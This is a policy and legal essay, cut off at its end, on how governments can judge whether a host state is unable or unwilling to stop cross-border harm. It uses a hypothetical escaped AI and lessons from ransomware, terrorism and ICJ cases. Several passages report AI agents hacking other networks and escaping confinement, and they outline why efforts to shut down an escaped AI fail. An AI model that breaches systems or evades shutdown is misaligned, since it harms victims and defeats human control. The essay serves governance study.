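# Telling whether a state truly cannot act or is pretending it cannot

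## What has to be judged, and what turns on the answer

When something inside one country does serious harm in another, the injured country usually cannot go in and stop it. Its police have no powers across the border, so its government has to ask the other country's government to act. That government sometimes replies that it cannot, because it lacks the police, the laws, the equipment or the control of its own territory. This is sometimes true, but some governments say it because the activity suits them or would be expensive to end, and claiming to be unable causes less trouble than refusing.

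In a hypothetical case, copies of an AI system that nobody controls are running in a data centre in State H and disrupting hospitals abroad. Staff lose access to patient records, surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances drive on to the next town. The government of one affected country asks H to shut the copies down, and H's government replies that it cannot.

State H is the host state, on whose territory the harmful activity takes place. An outside government that the activity harms or threatens has asked H to act, and must decide whether H's reply that it cannot is true. True and false replies look much alike from abroad, because in either case the data centre keeps running, the hospitals stay in trouble and H's foreign ministry expresses regret.

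The reply could be true. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether authorities in the United States could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so both swiftly and lawfully. It describes a series of escalating responses: monitoring the system, revoking its passwords and accounts, having the developer shut the model down, having the data centre's operator shut the building down, forcing network companies to cut the connection, and finally cutting the power. Any of these steps can fail. Copies may already be running on machines the developer does not control, a single missed network path is enough to keep the system connected, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid.

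If the United States would struggle to act, a poorer state that says it cannot may well be telling the truth. But a good part of the American difficulty is legal, and a government that answers to no independent court might get into the building faster than Washington could. A less innocent explanation is also possible, because on the same ladder, shutting down the building fails when the operator is "unwilling, unreachable, or compromised", and a foreign government watching the traffic cannot easily tell which.

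### Help or pressure

A host state that cannot act needs help, such as engineers, equipment, money or perhaps a foreign company's cooperation. One that can act but does not has to be persuaded, which in practice means pressure such as public blame, suspended aid or sanctions (bans on trade or payments). Pressuring a state that cannot act, or helping one that chooses not to, does more harm than doing nothing.

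Suppose H really cannot stop the copies, but the outside government is convinced that H is lying and imposes sanctions. H was already short of trained staff, working equipment and money, and the sanctions leave it with less of each. Export bans delay the hardware its engineers would need. The officials in H who argued for working with foreigners lose the argument at home. Meanwhile the copies keep running, and H will be less able to respond the next time something goes wrong on its territory.

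Now suppose H is sheltering the activity, and the outside government believes its plea and sends money, equipment and trainers. H then has a reason to let the activity continue, because the aid would end if the problem were solved. It also gains time. The information it receives may be more valuable than either, because a government that wants to help has to share which servers and accounts it has identified and how its investigators traced them. H can pass all of that on to the people or interests it is protecting. Other governments will notice that claiming to be unable to act brings these benefits.

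Both mistakes are hard for an outside government to notice while it is making them, and it can keep the wrong belief for years because each failure seems to confirm it. When pressure on a state that cannot act produces no result, the state looks stubborn, which encourages more pressure. Help to a state that will not act also fails, but that failure looks like a sign of deeper need and encourages more help.

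How sure the outside government has to be depends on how much damage each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that H truly cannot act. Let *A* be the damage done by pressing a state that cannot act, and *B* the damage done by helping a state that will not, each measured against what the right response would have achieved. Pressure is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *A*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B* / (*A* + *B*). If the two mistakes are equally damaging, this threshold is one half. If misplaced pressure does three times as much damage as misplaced help, the outside government should press only when it puts the chance of real inability below one quarter. It needs enough evidence to judge which side of the threshold *p* is on, not certainty, and it needs that evidence while its response can still make a difference.

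An outside government could also try to avoid choosing between help and pressure by offering help while threatening pressure. This is sometimes sensible, particularly when the help is cheap and the threat isn't carried out. It stops working once the threat is carried out, because sanctions on a country's banks and ministries tend to block the assistance meant for them.

### Ransomware, and how states ask each other for suspects and evidence

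Most of what is known about host states that claim to be too weak to stop digital harm comes from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data or machines until the victim pays. The older method was to scramble the files and sell the key. Van Benthem and Radu (2025), in *Responding to Ransomware Within the Boundaries of International Law*, describe a shift towards also copying the data and threatening to publish or sell it. They also describe a division of labour in which some people write the software, others break into networks, and others launder the money or even staff a help desk for victims. Arresting one of these people therefore does little to stop the others.

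The harm is physical as well as financial. At a United Nations Security Council briefing in November 2024, the US representative cited health experts' estimates that ransomware attacks had caused dozens of patient deaths in the United States. The hospitals in the State H case are invented, but real hospitals have faced such attacks.

When investigators trace a gang member to another country, one formal option is extradition, in which that country hands over a suspect or convicted person for trial or punishment in the state that asked. Extradition normally rests on a treaty and requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Many states also refuse to extradite their own citizens to any country, often because their constitutions forbid it. A state with an excellent police force can therefore lawfully refuse an extradition request.

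States use a separate formal procedure, called mutual legal assistance, to help each other gather evidence for criminal cases. A prosecutor in one country asks the authorities in another to obtain bank records, copy a server or question a witness, and they send back the material in a form that a court will accept. These requests often take months, even between friendly governments with competent officials. That delay is tolerable in a fraud case but far too long in the case of State H.

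The rule to extradite or prosecute is meant to close the gap left when states refuse extradition. It requires a state that will not hand over a suspect to put the case to its own prosecutors. The rule appears in many treaties on serious crimes, including the 1984 convention against torture, and it binds only where a treaty or some other source of law imposes it. It does not guarantee a conviction, or even a trial, because prosecutors may honestly find the evidence too weak. But a state that cites its constitution when it refuses to extradite a citizen must still explain what it did with the case.

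### What governments have already conceded

Governments fighting ransomware have long acknowledged that states fail to act for more than one reason. In October 2021 ministers and representatives of 31 countries and the European Union met online to found what became the Counter Ransomware Initiative. In the White House's *Joint Statement of the Ministers and Representatives from the Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2021), they promised to act against cybercrime on their own territory and to press others to do the same, to "eliminate safe havens", territories where, in practice, nobody pursues people who commit crimes abroad. They also promised coordinated diplomatic action towards states that do not address cybercriminals' activities.

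The next paragraph of the statement acknowledges that a shortage of police or technical skill can be a "significant limiting" influence on what a government manages to do about cybercrime. It proposes coordinated capacity building, which usually means training, equipment and money. The statement therefore includes both pressure and help under diplomacy, but it gives no rule for deciding which states should get which. Its only condition for coordinated action is that a state does not address the activity, which is true both of a state with no cybercrime police and of one whose cybercrime police deliberately ignore it.

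The Counter Ransomware Initiative was still combining the two remedies in 2025. In its *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025), 74 members again pledged to deny ransomware criminals safe haven, while a branch led by Germany and Nigeria worked on diplomacy and capacity building. Five member countries had used the initiative's online portal to ask other members for help since the previous summit. The members admitted that "despite our best efforts, we are failing to deter or degrade ransomware actors". *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pérez-Alonso, Kate Pundyk and Han Kim, 2026) reports that the next summit, in October 2026, ended without a published joint statement. These results don't prove that the members misjudged particular host states, since ransomware is profitable and would be hard to suppress in any case, but they do mean that the initiative can't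 be cited as proof that either remedy works.

Van Benthem and Radu write that ransomware groups most often operate from havens that are unwilling to take decisive steps against them. The state sometimes sponsors the group and sometimes tolerates it because the damage abroad serves its own ends. An outside government would still be wrong to start by presuming that any host state pleading weakness is lying, because the claim is about where most groups operate, not how most states behave. A few havens could host most of the world's gangs even if most states that plead weakness were honest.

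### Why the evidence comes from ransomware

Ransomware is an especially useful case for judging a host state's intentions because outside governments have repeatedly named suspects, sent requests, received replies and then been able to watch what the host state did. The record is still growing. The research organisation Virtual Routes keeps a public tracker of measures against ransomware, and its *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) announced 24 new entries, 20 of them on developments between July and September 2026.

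AI has nothing comparable. The relevant danger is loss of control, which Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues, who adopt this definition, separate it from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary system failure, because in both of those a government can order an owner to act. In a loss of control, the owner may be willing to act but unable to. The burden then falls on the host state, which governs the place where the machines are. Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so a host state could spend the first hours disputing whether there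 was an emergency.

Several incidents in 2026 were close enough to the case at issue that they have to be ruled out. In July, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that an OpenAI system trained to probe for digital weaknesses had independently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health site in June. The agent reached both public and nonpublic data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*.

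The Australian case is the nearest thing to State H on record, because it crossed a border and involved a health system. It differs in that no host state had to say whether it could stop the agents, because their owner could. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which apologised and said it had since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned. Australia complained about the delay, since OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August but did not notify Medicare, the public health insurer, until 10 September. Sourbut (2026) makes the same distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. AI systems have already broken into other people's networks and out of their own confinement, but full escape, which the State H case presupposes,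 was still hypothetical when he wrote in October.

According to Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026), the AI company Anthropic thinks models may be months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and televisions. If a system could do this, many more states, rich and poor, would truly be unable to act. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can find it and order a shutdown.

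No history of states responding to escaped AI systems exists yet, so the ransomware record has to serve instead. It is most useful for comparing what governments say when another state asks them to act with what they do afterwards. It is a poor guide to technical difficulty, because police can arrest the members of a gang but not an escaped AI system. Motives may differ too, since a host state can profit from a gang that leaves its own citizens alone and has less reason to expect the same restraint from software that nobody controls. The ransomware record also built up over years of letters and court filings, while the hospitals in the State H case have only hours.

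## What counts as being unable, and what counts as being unwilling

A host state is unable to stop an activity if the activity would have continued past the deadline even if the government had made stopping it a priority and accepted the help it was offered. The state is unwilling if the activity would have ended in time under those conditions, but the government let it run. Both definitions are awkward to apply because they depend on what would have happened in circumstances that never came about. But a definition based only on what the state did couldn't distinguish the two cases, since the data centre in State H keeps running in both.

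H is unable to act if it could not stop the activity in time to prevent the harm, either on its own with its best people on the job or with foreign help. Suppose the hospitals can manage for twelve hours without patient records, and H's engineers would need three days to find and shut down the copies on their own but only six hours with a foreign team helping by telephone. H is then able to act, and if it refuses the help it is unwilling. If the work would take twenty hours even with the foreign team, H is unable, whether or not anyone in its government cares about foreign hospitals. A minister who says "we cannot" may therefore be telling the truth even while hoping the trouble continues.

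A workable measure of "priority" is what the same government does when a comparable activity threatens its own rule. The word can't mean unlimited effort, since most states could do most things if they emptied the treasury. "Help on offer" means help that somebody has actually offered, in a form the host state could use. "Stopping" an activity can't mean stopping it perfectly. Deeks (2012) points out that even a strong army rarely roots out every member of an armed group, in *Unwilling or Unable*, a legal study of when a state may use force against such a group on another state's territory. A plan that promises less than complete removal is therefore not a sign of bad faith.

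Whether a government is unable or unwilling is a separate question from whether it is to blame. It can be unwilling for reasons most people would sympathise with, or unable through its own fault.

### Six kinds of inability

A government cannot act against a threat it does not know about. The Cyber Policy Portal, a United Nations reference site, describes a scenario in which one state attacks another through computers in a third country without that country's government knowing. Byman (2005), in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, describes a similar case in Indonesia before 2001, where al-Qaeda had significant support and the government was unaware of it. This kind of inability should end when someone tells the government, if the information is specific enough to act on. Often it isn't, because the details would expose the sender's sources. Byman notes that the 9/11 Commission found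 the United States had often not given Saudi Arabia enough information to act against suspect charities.

A government may also know about the activity but lack the legal power to end it. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, an invented case from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, the host state replies that its laws do not let it intervene in privately owned infrastructure. The American difficulty over cutting power to a data centre is a real example. Outsiders can check such a claim more easily than most, because laws are usually public.

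Lack of technical means is harder to see from abroad. Before September 2001, Saudi Arabia had no system of financial regulation and did not oversee its charities. Because it did not tax its citizens, it often did not collect the basic financial data needed to control terrorist funding, so even a willing official would have had few records to search.

Some governments do not control all of their territory. By 1970 North Vietnamese forces had driven Cambodian police and officials out of many border districts, and Prince Sihanouk, Cambodia's ruler, admitted that he could not remove them. His army had about 30,000 badly equipped men. In 1996 Turkey made a similar claim about northern Iraq, where Baghdad no longer exercised authority and Kurdish fighters had bases. According to Deeks, both host states accepted the facts. Governments dislike admitting this, which is a reason to give the admission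 some credit. Lack of full control is also common. Maurer observes in *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) that very few states have effectively held a monopoly on force.

In other cases the state's own officers are the obstacle. When raiders crossed from Mexico into Texas in the 1870s, their friends held military and political control of the Mexican states along the border, so an order from Mexico City might have achieved little. The United States had the same trouble a generation earlier, when rebels against British rule in Canada operated from American soil. Britain complained that an American militia regiment had looked on while gunmen fired from an American island.

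A government may have everything it needs to act except time. The American side in that dispute replied that the frontier was too long for either country to guard every mile, so there might be an outbreak that neither "may be able to suppress in a day". Similarly, a competent police unit that can solve a fraud in a year may be unable to stop an AI system overnight. Lack of time is probably the reason honest governments would give most often for failing to act in an AI emergency, and a dishonest government could easily give it too.

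### What happened when Saudi Arabia's priorities changed

When a government that has long claimed to be too weak to act suddenly has its own reasons to act, observers can come close to seeing what it could do if it were willing. Byman's account of Saudi Arabia and al-Qaeda is the best example.

The Saudi government really was weak. Financial records were missing, decisions were highly centralised, competent bureaucrats were few, and many ministries amounted to one important man and a staff who could not decide anything without him. Lee Wolosky, a former official on the US National Security Council, said the Saudis often did not get to the second item on an American list of requests. But the royal family also made little effort to repair these institutions, and it had reasons to leave them as they were. Jihadist causes were popular, the family drew its legitimacy from religion, and its members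 believed they had dealt with al-Qaeda inside the kingdom in the mid-1990s.

American pressure after September 2001 produced investigations and promises, but the Saudis never carried out many of the promised steps on terrorist finance. On 12 May 2003, attacks on housing compounds in Saudi Arabia killed 34 people. The government then arrested 200 to 500 militants and hundreds of suspected sympathisers. It tightened rules on informal money transfers and on charitable gifts abroad, published the names and photographs of wanted men, and let American officials train its investigators in tracing money.

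The American training raised Saudi capacity at the same time as the attacks raised Saudi interest, so the results cannot be credited to political will alone. The definition of inability allows for this, since it assumes that the state takes the help on offer. Within about a year, a state that had seemed incapable of much was doing a good deal. Some weaknesses remained even after the Saudis became willing to act. When Byman wrote in early 2005, oversight of charities was still incomplete and many of the new measures were untested. Most of what had looked like inability before 2003 was a choice not to build the means, and a smaller part was real inability, as the Saudis had said.

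### From indifference to direction

Unwilling governments differ in how deeply they are involved. An indifferent government knows about the activity, or could easily find out, but gains little from it and does not think stopping it is worth the trouble. Before the September 2001 attacks, al-Qaeda recruited and raised money in Germany with relatively little interference. Germany did not sponsor al-Qaeda, but its inaction helped the plotters.

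Toleration is more deliberate, because the government knows about the activity and leaves it alone, without directing or paying for it. Byman calls this passive support, which he defines as knowingly letting a terrorist group raise money, find refuge or recruit on the government's territory without giving the group direct aid. His cases include Greece, which tolerated the November 17 group, and the United States, which knowingly allowed fundraising for the Provisional Irish Republican Army. Governments do this when the cause is popular at home, when the group does not threaten them, or when inaction does them little harm.

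A government that protects offenders goes further and acts to keep them out of reach, for example by warning them, releasing them or keeping investigators away. Martin Van Buren, the American president during the Canadian troubles, freed a Canadian rebel from custody in the hope of winning votes, according to the history that Deeks cites. His government already held the man and could have kept him in prison. When such protection comes to light, it is the easiest form of unwillingness to prove, because a lack of means cannot explain it.

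In the most extreme cases, the state directs the activity. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), a review of Maurer's book, describes Chosun Expo, a company that American prosecutors called a front for the North Korean government. It employed Park Jin Hyok, whom the prosecutors charged over a hacking conspiracy that included the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. A manager supervised the staff, and a political attaché watched them. The company also did ordinary programming work for paying customers, which gave the government some distance from the hacking.

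The more deeply a state is involved in something, the more easily it can usually stop it, but a state can also start something willingly and later find that it cannot stop it. Hired agents have interests of their own, and Mannan describes how governments screen them, monitor them and set them to compete with one another for fear of losing control. Pakistan, for example, backed jihadist groups fighting Indian rule in Kashmir, and their membership came to overlap with that of sectarian groups at home, one of which tried to kill the Pakistani prime minister in 1999.

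### Where Byman, Healey and Maurer disagree

Byman wrote about terrorism, and two later writers drew up comparable scales for hacking. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, argues that policymakers often need to know "who is to blame?" more than who was at the keyboard, and that nations should answer for major attacks launched from their territory or by their citizens. His ten-step scale begins with a state that forbids attacks and helps to stop them, then one that forbids them but is too weak to stop them, then one that ignores them. The later steps run from encouragement, through various kinds of support and direct orders, up to attacks by the state's own forces, with a separate step for officers who act without authority.

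Maurer describes three types of relationship between states and hacker groups. In delegation, the state gives tasks to a group and keeps it under close control. In orchestration, the state provides money, equipment or ideas to a group that shares its aims, and leaves the group more freedom. In sanctioning, the state approves of a group's activities by staying silent. A review of Maurer's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes sanctioning as ignoring a group's activities when that inaction effectively enables them.

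Healey, Byman and Maurer treat weak states differently. Healey includes well-meaning but weak states on his scale of responsibility. Byman does not count them as passive supporters of terrorism. By his definition, Somalia was not a passive supporter of al-Qaeda, though the group was active there, because the government was far too weak to confront it. Maurer's definition of a proxy requires that a state enable the hacking "knowingly, whether actively or passively", which also seems to exclude weak states. Healey's approach suits a victim who wants someone to respond. Byman's is better for choosing between help and pressure because it separates states that need different treatment.

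They also differ over how much a government has to know. Byman's main definition includes the word "knowingly", but a footnote extends the low end of passive support to governments that misjudge the threat or deliberately avoid building the capacity to meet it. Maurer describes a "beneficiary" who enables the hacking, so his scheme poorly fits a state that gains nothing and won't make the effort to stop it. In Healey's terms, such a state would be ignoring the attacks if it knew about them.

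The line between passive and active support also differs between schemes. Byman says passive support may include the spread of an ideology that helps a group recruit, whereas Maurer counts support with ideas as part of orchestration. A government whose television channels praise "patriotic hackers" could therefore be a passive supporter in Byman's scheme and an active one in Maurer's. None of the three schemes has a separate step for protection, although a government that tips off suspects before a raid has plainly done more than tolerate them.

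All three scales mainly measure a state's involvement in an activity. Apart from Healey's second step and Byman's footnote, they have little bearing on whether the state could have stopped the activity by the deadline, so an outside government has to assess that separately.

### Hard cases

Suppose H's government has said for five years that the law gives it no power over private data centres, while its parliament has passed everything else the government wanted. If H has only hours to act, it may be truly unable to, unless it has emergency powers. Over the five years it was unwilling, because parliament would have changed the law if the government had made that a priority. The answer depends on the time available, *T*, so the complaint has to state whether it is about the failure to act within hours or the failure to change the law over five years. Constitutional rules take longer to change,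 but they tend to cover less than governments imply. For instance, Russia's constitution bars the extradition of Russian citizens but doesn't stop Russian prosecutors from trying them in Russia.

A government that would fall if it acted is harder to classify. Deeks allows that moving against a group with popular support can use up too much of a government's political capital, and she quotes a 1972 observation that no Arab government "appeared able to risk" a serious campaign against guerrillas attacking Israel. That phrase mixes ability with willingness, which can be separated by asking whether the government would have lasted long enough to act. H was unwilling, though understandably, if the police would have shut down the data centre before the government lost power, and unable if a coup would have removed the ministers before the police got there. An outside government can sometimes reduce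 the political damage by keeping its own part quiet. After 2001, the Saudi rulers feared that open cooperation would make them look like American pawns, and a good deal of cooperation against terrorism does take place in private.

Deeks also mentions, in a footnote, a dictator who keeps his army weak so that it can't overthrow him. When a foreign government asks him to clear out an armed camp, he has no soldiers fit for the job. Under the definition in Byman's footnote, he is a passive supporter if he deliberately avoided building the capacity. Under the counterfactual definition, he is unable to clear the camp this week and unwilling to meet the older request to build a force that could. If a competent unit takes eighteen months to train and foreign governments first offered to train one three years ago, they can fairly complain about the delay, but he still has no unit to send now. His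 motive also matters to what they offer next. He might accept a dozen computer specialists, who can't stage a coup, even if he would refuse a battalion.

If H turns down foreign engineers who could have stopped the copies in time, it is unwilling under the definition, whatever its reason. It may have a good reason, such as fear of spying. When the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad, it used a vaccination campaign as cover for an attempt to collect DNA from his household. The sensible response to this fear is to change the offer, for example to written instructions, equipment without a crew, or engineers from a country H trusts. Georgia arranged something similar for itself in 2002, when Russia was bombing Chechen rebels in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge and doubted that Georgia could restore order there. Georgia asked the United States for training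 and equipment instead. If H refuses every version of the help, fear of spying no longer excuses its refusal.

In the last of these cases, the government is willing to act but its security service protects the offenders. International law mostly treats the state as one body. The research institute Chatham House explained in 2026 that the conduct of a state organ, such as a military intelligence agency, counts as the conduct of the state itself, so a president cannot disown the service in a legal argument. But he may really be unable to make it obey. The test is then whether an order from him, backed by dismissals and arrests, would have ended the protection in time. It probably would have if he had already sacked intelligence chiefs for lesser reasons, and probably would not have if his predecessors had lost office trying to do the same. Sometimes an officer sells protection for his own profit,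 as did a Russian security officer who later went to prison for taking bribes from hackers. An outside government may do best to help the president's government and put pressure on the service, for example by sanctioning named officers, because this does less harm to the people trying to cooperate.

### Pakistan and Osama bin Laden

Pakistan's dealings with al-Qaeda involved most of these difficulties. According to Byman, Pakistan in the 1990s actively supported militant groups in Kashmir and the Taliban in Afghanistan, and passively supported al-Qaeda, which trained fighters for both. Al-Qaeda had safe houses and training camps in Pakistan. Pakistan tolerated this partly as a matter of policy and partly out of weakness, because religious parties had grown too strong for governments in Islamabad to risk alienating them.

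After September 2001 Pakistan changed sides under heavy American pressure. The United States pledged $3 billion in aid and waived many of its nuclear sanctions, and Pakistani officials worked with the Americans on hundreds of arrests, including that of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September 11 attacks. He was caught in Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters, and Western diplomats wondered how he had managed to live there. Meanwhile Pakistan moved against al-Qaeda but tried to keep the Kashmir groups strong, although they were closely connected to al-Qaeda.

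On 2 May 2011, American forces flew into Pakistan without its consent and killed bin Laden in a walled house in Abbottabad, near the country's main military academy. Pakistan objected to the raid as an "unauthorized unilateral action". American officials suggested that they had not warned Pakistan because doing so might have compromised the mission. Deeks infers that the United States had judged Pakistan unwilling or unable to deal with bin Laden. The United States did not need to decide which, because a raid made sense in either case.

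Pakistan appointed the Abbottabad Commission, an inquiry led by Supreme Court judge Javed Iqbal that heard more than 200 witnesses. The government kept the report secret until Al Jazeera published a leaked copy in July 2013. The commission concluded that bin Laden had been in Pakistan since 2002 and in the Abbottabad house since 2005. It blamed negligence and incompetence at almost every level of government. Local officials showed no curiosity about a large house with very high walls and no telephone line, on land bought under a false identity. A policeman once stopped a car carrying bin Laden for speeding and let it go. The main intelligence service had in effect given up looking for him by 2005. The commission found no proof that the state had hidden him, but it did not rule out that people on the fringes of the intelligence establishment had helped.

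Incompetence explains much of this. Each office that dealt with the house had one small piece of information, and none was responsible for combining the pieces. Pakistan had also helped catch other al-Qaeda leaders, and militants had repeatedly tried to assassinate its president, Pervez Musharraf, so the country's rulers had their own reasons to want the organisation broken. Letters that American forces took from the house, some of which the US Army's Combating Terrorism Center published in 2012, do not explicitly mention support from Pakistani institutions.

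Those who suspect complicity can point out that the same house stood for years in a garrison town, among officers whose colleagues had worked with bin Laden and other future al-Qaeda leaders against the Soviet army in the 1980s. Al-Qaeda had sympathisers in the Pakistani military, and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had ties to several of its members. If a few serving or retired officers were hiding bin Laden, they are unlikely to have put it in writing, and he had good reason to leave them out of his letters. A lack of documents is therefore much stronger evidence against an official policy of sheltering him than against help from a handful of people.

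The evidence could not settle the matter partly because the two explanations are compatible. A small group could have hidden bin Laden while the rest of the government was too disorganised to notice. The other reason is that the United States never made the request that would have tested Pakistan's intentions. If it had given the army chief the address and watched the house, it would soon have learned something about the army chief, but it might have lost bin Laden. Saying nothing was reasonable given that risk, but it means that nobody will ever know what Pakistan would have done.

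The question is easier to answer separately for each thing Pakistan might have done. Finding bin Laden was difficult. The Americans spent far more on the search and traced his courier to the house only in 2010, so Pakistan might have failed even with a serious effort. But if its intelligence service had stopped looking by 2005, its ignorance after that date was partly a choice. The earlier arrests had shown that Pakistan was well able to arrest him at a known address, so only its willingness was in doubt. Permitting an American raid would have required no police, soldiers or equipment. The government's angry protest after the raid suggests that it would have refused, although it could hardly have said anything else in public.

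Pakistan was thus possibly unable to find him, probably able to seize him, and certainly able to let someone else do it. The question of whether it was unable or unwilling has no single answer, and the same is true of most host states that plead weakness. Byman (2008), in *Terrorism*, argues that Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other states failed to rein in violent groups because of a combination of state weakness and their governments' own wish for security. Byman (2022), in *Understanding, and Misunderstanding, State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, calls the official American list of state sponsors "analytically muddy" and proposes splitting it into several lists by type of conduct.

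An outside government dealing with State H should divide its request in the same way and judge each act separately. H may have nobody who can find the copies on its network, but still be able to hand over the data centre's connection records, order the operator to answer foreign engineers' questions, or sign a permission for those engineers to work remotely. H should have to give a separate reason for each act it says it cannot do.

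## The legal duty to act within one's means, and who must prove the effort

States have a duty, which lawyers call due diligence, to make reasonable efforts within their means to stop serious harm to other states from their territory. An international court judging State H would ask whether its government made such an effort to stop the copies once it knew about them. The court would probably not need to decide whether the government was unable or unwilling.

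A state can breach its legal duty whether or not it could have stopped the copies. A government that did not try has breached the duty even if it could never have succeeded, but one that made a decent effort and failed has met it, even if an all-out effort would have worked. A ruling on due diligence is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a state needs help or pressure. But such a ruling requires someone to produce evidence of what the host state did, and judges have disagreed about who that should be.

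### From Albanian mines to a duty of effort

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain never proved who laid the mines, but in its Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible. Albania had watched the strait closely, and experts found that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines, so the judges inferred that it knew about the minelaying. They wrote that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states.

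The judgment implies two conditions, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The state must know of the harm, and reasonable action must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it. The presence of the mines in Albanian waters was not enough to prove that Albania knew about them. The judges also considered the possibility that someone laid the mines the night before the explosions. In that case, Albania may have had no time to notify all shipping, but it could still have warned the approaching ships.

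The Court applied similar reasoning to Iran in 1980, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. It held Iran responsible because the Iranian authorities knew what was happening, had the means to protect the embassy and did not use them.

State H's duty begins with knowledge, which a sufficiently specific message from the outside government provides. Governments disagree about what happens when nobody has sent a message. Norway's legal position, one of many on the *Due diligence* page of the Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database, is that a state is responsible for what it should have known. Norway thinks this is easier to show if the attackers used well-known malware that is easy to detect. New Zealand argued in 2020 that any binding duty should require actual knowledge.

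H must also have some power over the source of the harm, such as engineers who can disconnect the data centre's machines or legal authority over its operator. The effort it owes depends on the danger. Norway's standard is conduct "appropriate and proportional to the degree of risk". While hospitals are without patient records, a written request to the operator the following week would fall well short of that standard.

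If H does all this and the copies survive, it has still met its duty. Lawyers call due diligence an obligation of conduct, which a state meets by taking the right steps, as opposed to an obligation of result, which it meets only by succeeding. No government can guarantee that nobody on its territory will ever hurt foreigners, and one that tried would have to watch everybody all the time.

### Uganda's complaint against Zaire

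The leading case on a state that pleaded weakness is *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (International Court of Justice, 2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 for sending troops into its territory. The Court largely agreed with the Congo, but it also had to rule on a counter-claim. Uganda complained that armed groups based in the Congo (known as Zaire until 1997) had been attacking it since 1994, and that successive Congolese governments had supported or tolerated them. It argued that the Corfu Channel principle forbade a state to help such groups and also imposed a "duty of vigilance" to make sure that it did not tolerate them. This is an older name for much the same duty of effort.

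The Court divided the complaint into three periods. The first ended in May 1997, when Laurent-Désiré Kabila took power from Mobutu Sese Seko. Uganda's evidence that Mobutu's government had supported the rebels was mostly uncorroborated Ugandan military intelligence, and many of the statements were unsigned. One supposed eyewitness, a deserter, offered little more than a sentence about weapons that came from Sudan "with the help of Zaire government". The Court found that Uganda had not proved active support.

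Toleration was a separate issue, because the Congo admitted that anti-Ugandan groups had operated on its territory since at least 1986. The Court accepted that customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, forbids a state to tolerate armed activities aimed at overthrowing another government. It still rejected Uganda's complaint. Uganda itself had said that the rebels could operate "unimpeded" because the border region was mountainous, lay more than 1,500 kilometres from the capital, and had seen almost no central government under Mobutu. Rebels fighting Zaire also operated there, and neither government could stop either group. On the evidence before it, the Court could not conclude that Zaire's "absence of action" amounted to tolerating the anti-Ugandan rebels.

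The presence of anti-Zairean rebels is the best of these reasons, because a government that fails to clear its own enemies out of the same hills is probably not deliberately sparing its neighbour's enemies.

The rest of the reasoning is weaker. Neither government could end the attacks, but this shows only that complete success was out of reach. The paragraph mentions no patrol, arrest or request for help by Zaire. The Court infers from Zaire's inability to end the attacks that Zaire was not at fault for failing to try, and an obligation of conduct doesn't permit that inference. The majority could reply that "tolerating" implies a choice, which Uganda had to prove. But the Court itself had framed the issue as whether Zaire breached its duty of vigilance by tolerating the rebels, and vigilance requires some action.

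Uganda also weakened its own case by describing the border as lawless. It meant to show how freely the rebels moved, but the judges treated the description as evidence that Zaire could not stop them. If an outside government complains to H about its "total lack of control" over its data centres, H's lawyers will probably quote the phrase as evidence that H could not act.

During the second period, from May 1997 to early August 1998, Kabila's government acted against the rebels by carrying out joint operations with Uganda, letting Ugandan troops deploy in the border area, and signing an agreement on border security in April 1998. The attacks continued, but the Court found no breach because the terrain had kept both governments from stopping them "despite their efforts". Within a year, then, a poor government had taken useful steps on the same border, and two of them, signing an agreement and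 admitting a neighbour's soldiers, did not require a strong army. This suggests that Mobutu could have done more, although he had less reason to trust Uganda, which had cooperated with Kabila's movement.

For the last period, after Uganda intervened, the Court held that the Congo could lawfully fight back and found no proof that Congolese soldiers had joined the rebels' attacks. The Court rejected the whole counter-claim by fourteen votes to three, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005).

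Uganda had appointed one of the three dissenters, James Kateka, to sit in the case, as the Court's rules allow. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* (2005), he complains that the theme of Congolese inability "recurs throughout the Judgment". The majority had cited a 1998 report suggesting that Sudanese support for one rebel group reflected the Congo's lack of control over its border, and he thought they should have examined the point further. He also accused the Congolese leadership of playing a "dual role" in the second period by cooperating with Uganda while befriending Sudan and the rebels. His appointment by Uganda is a reason for some caution, but his suspicion is not absurd, because a government playing both sides would also want its neighbour to see joint operations.

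### Two judges who wanted to see the effort

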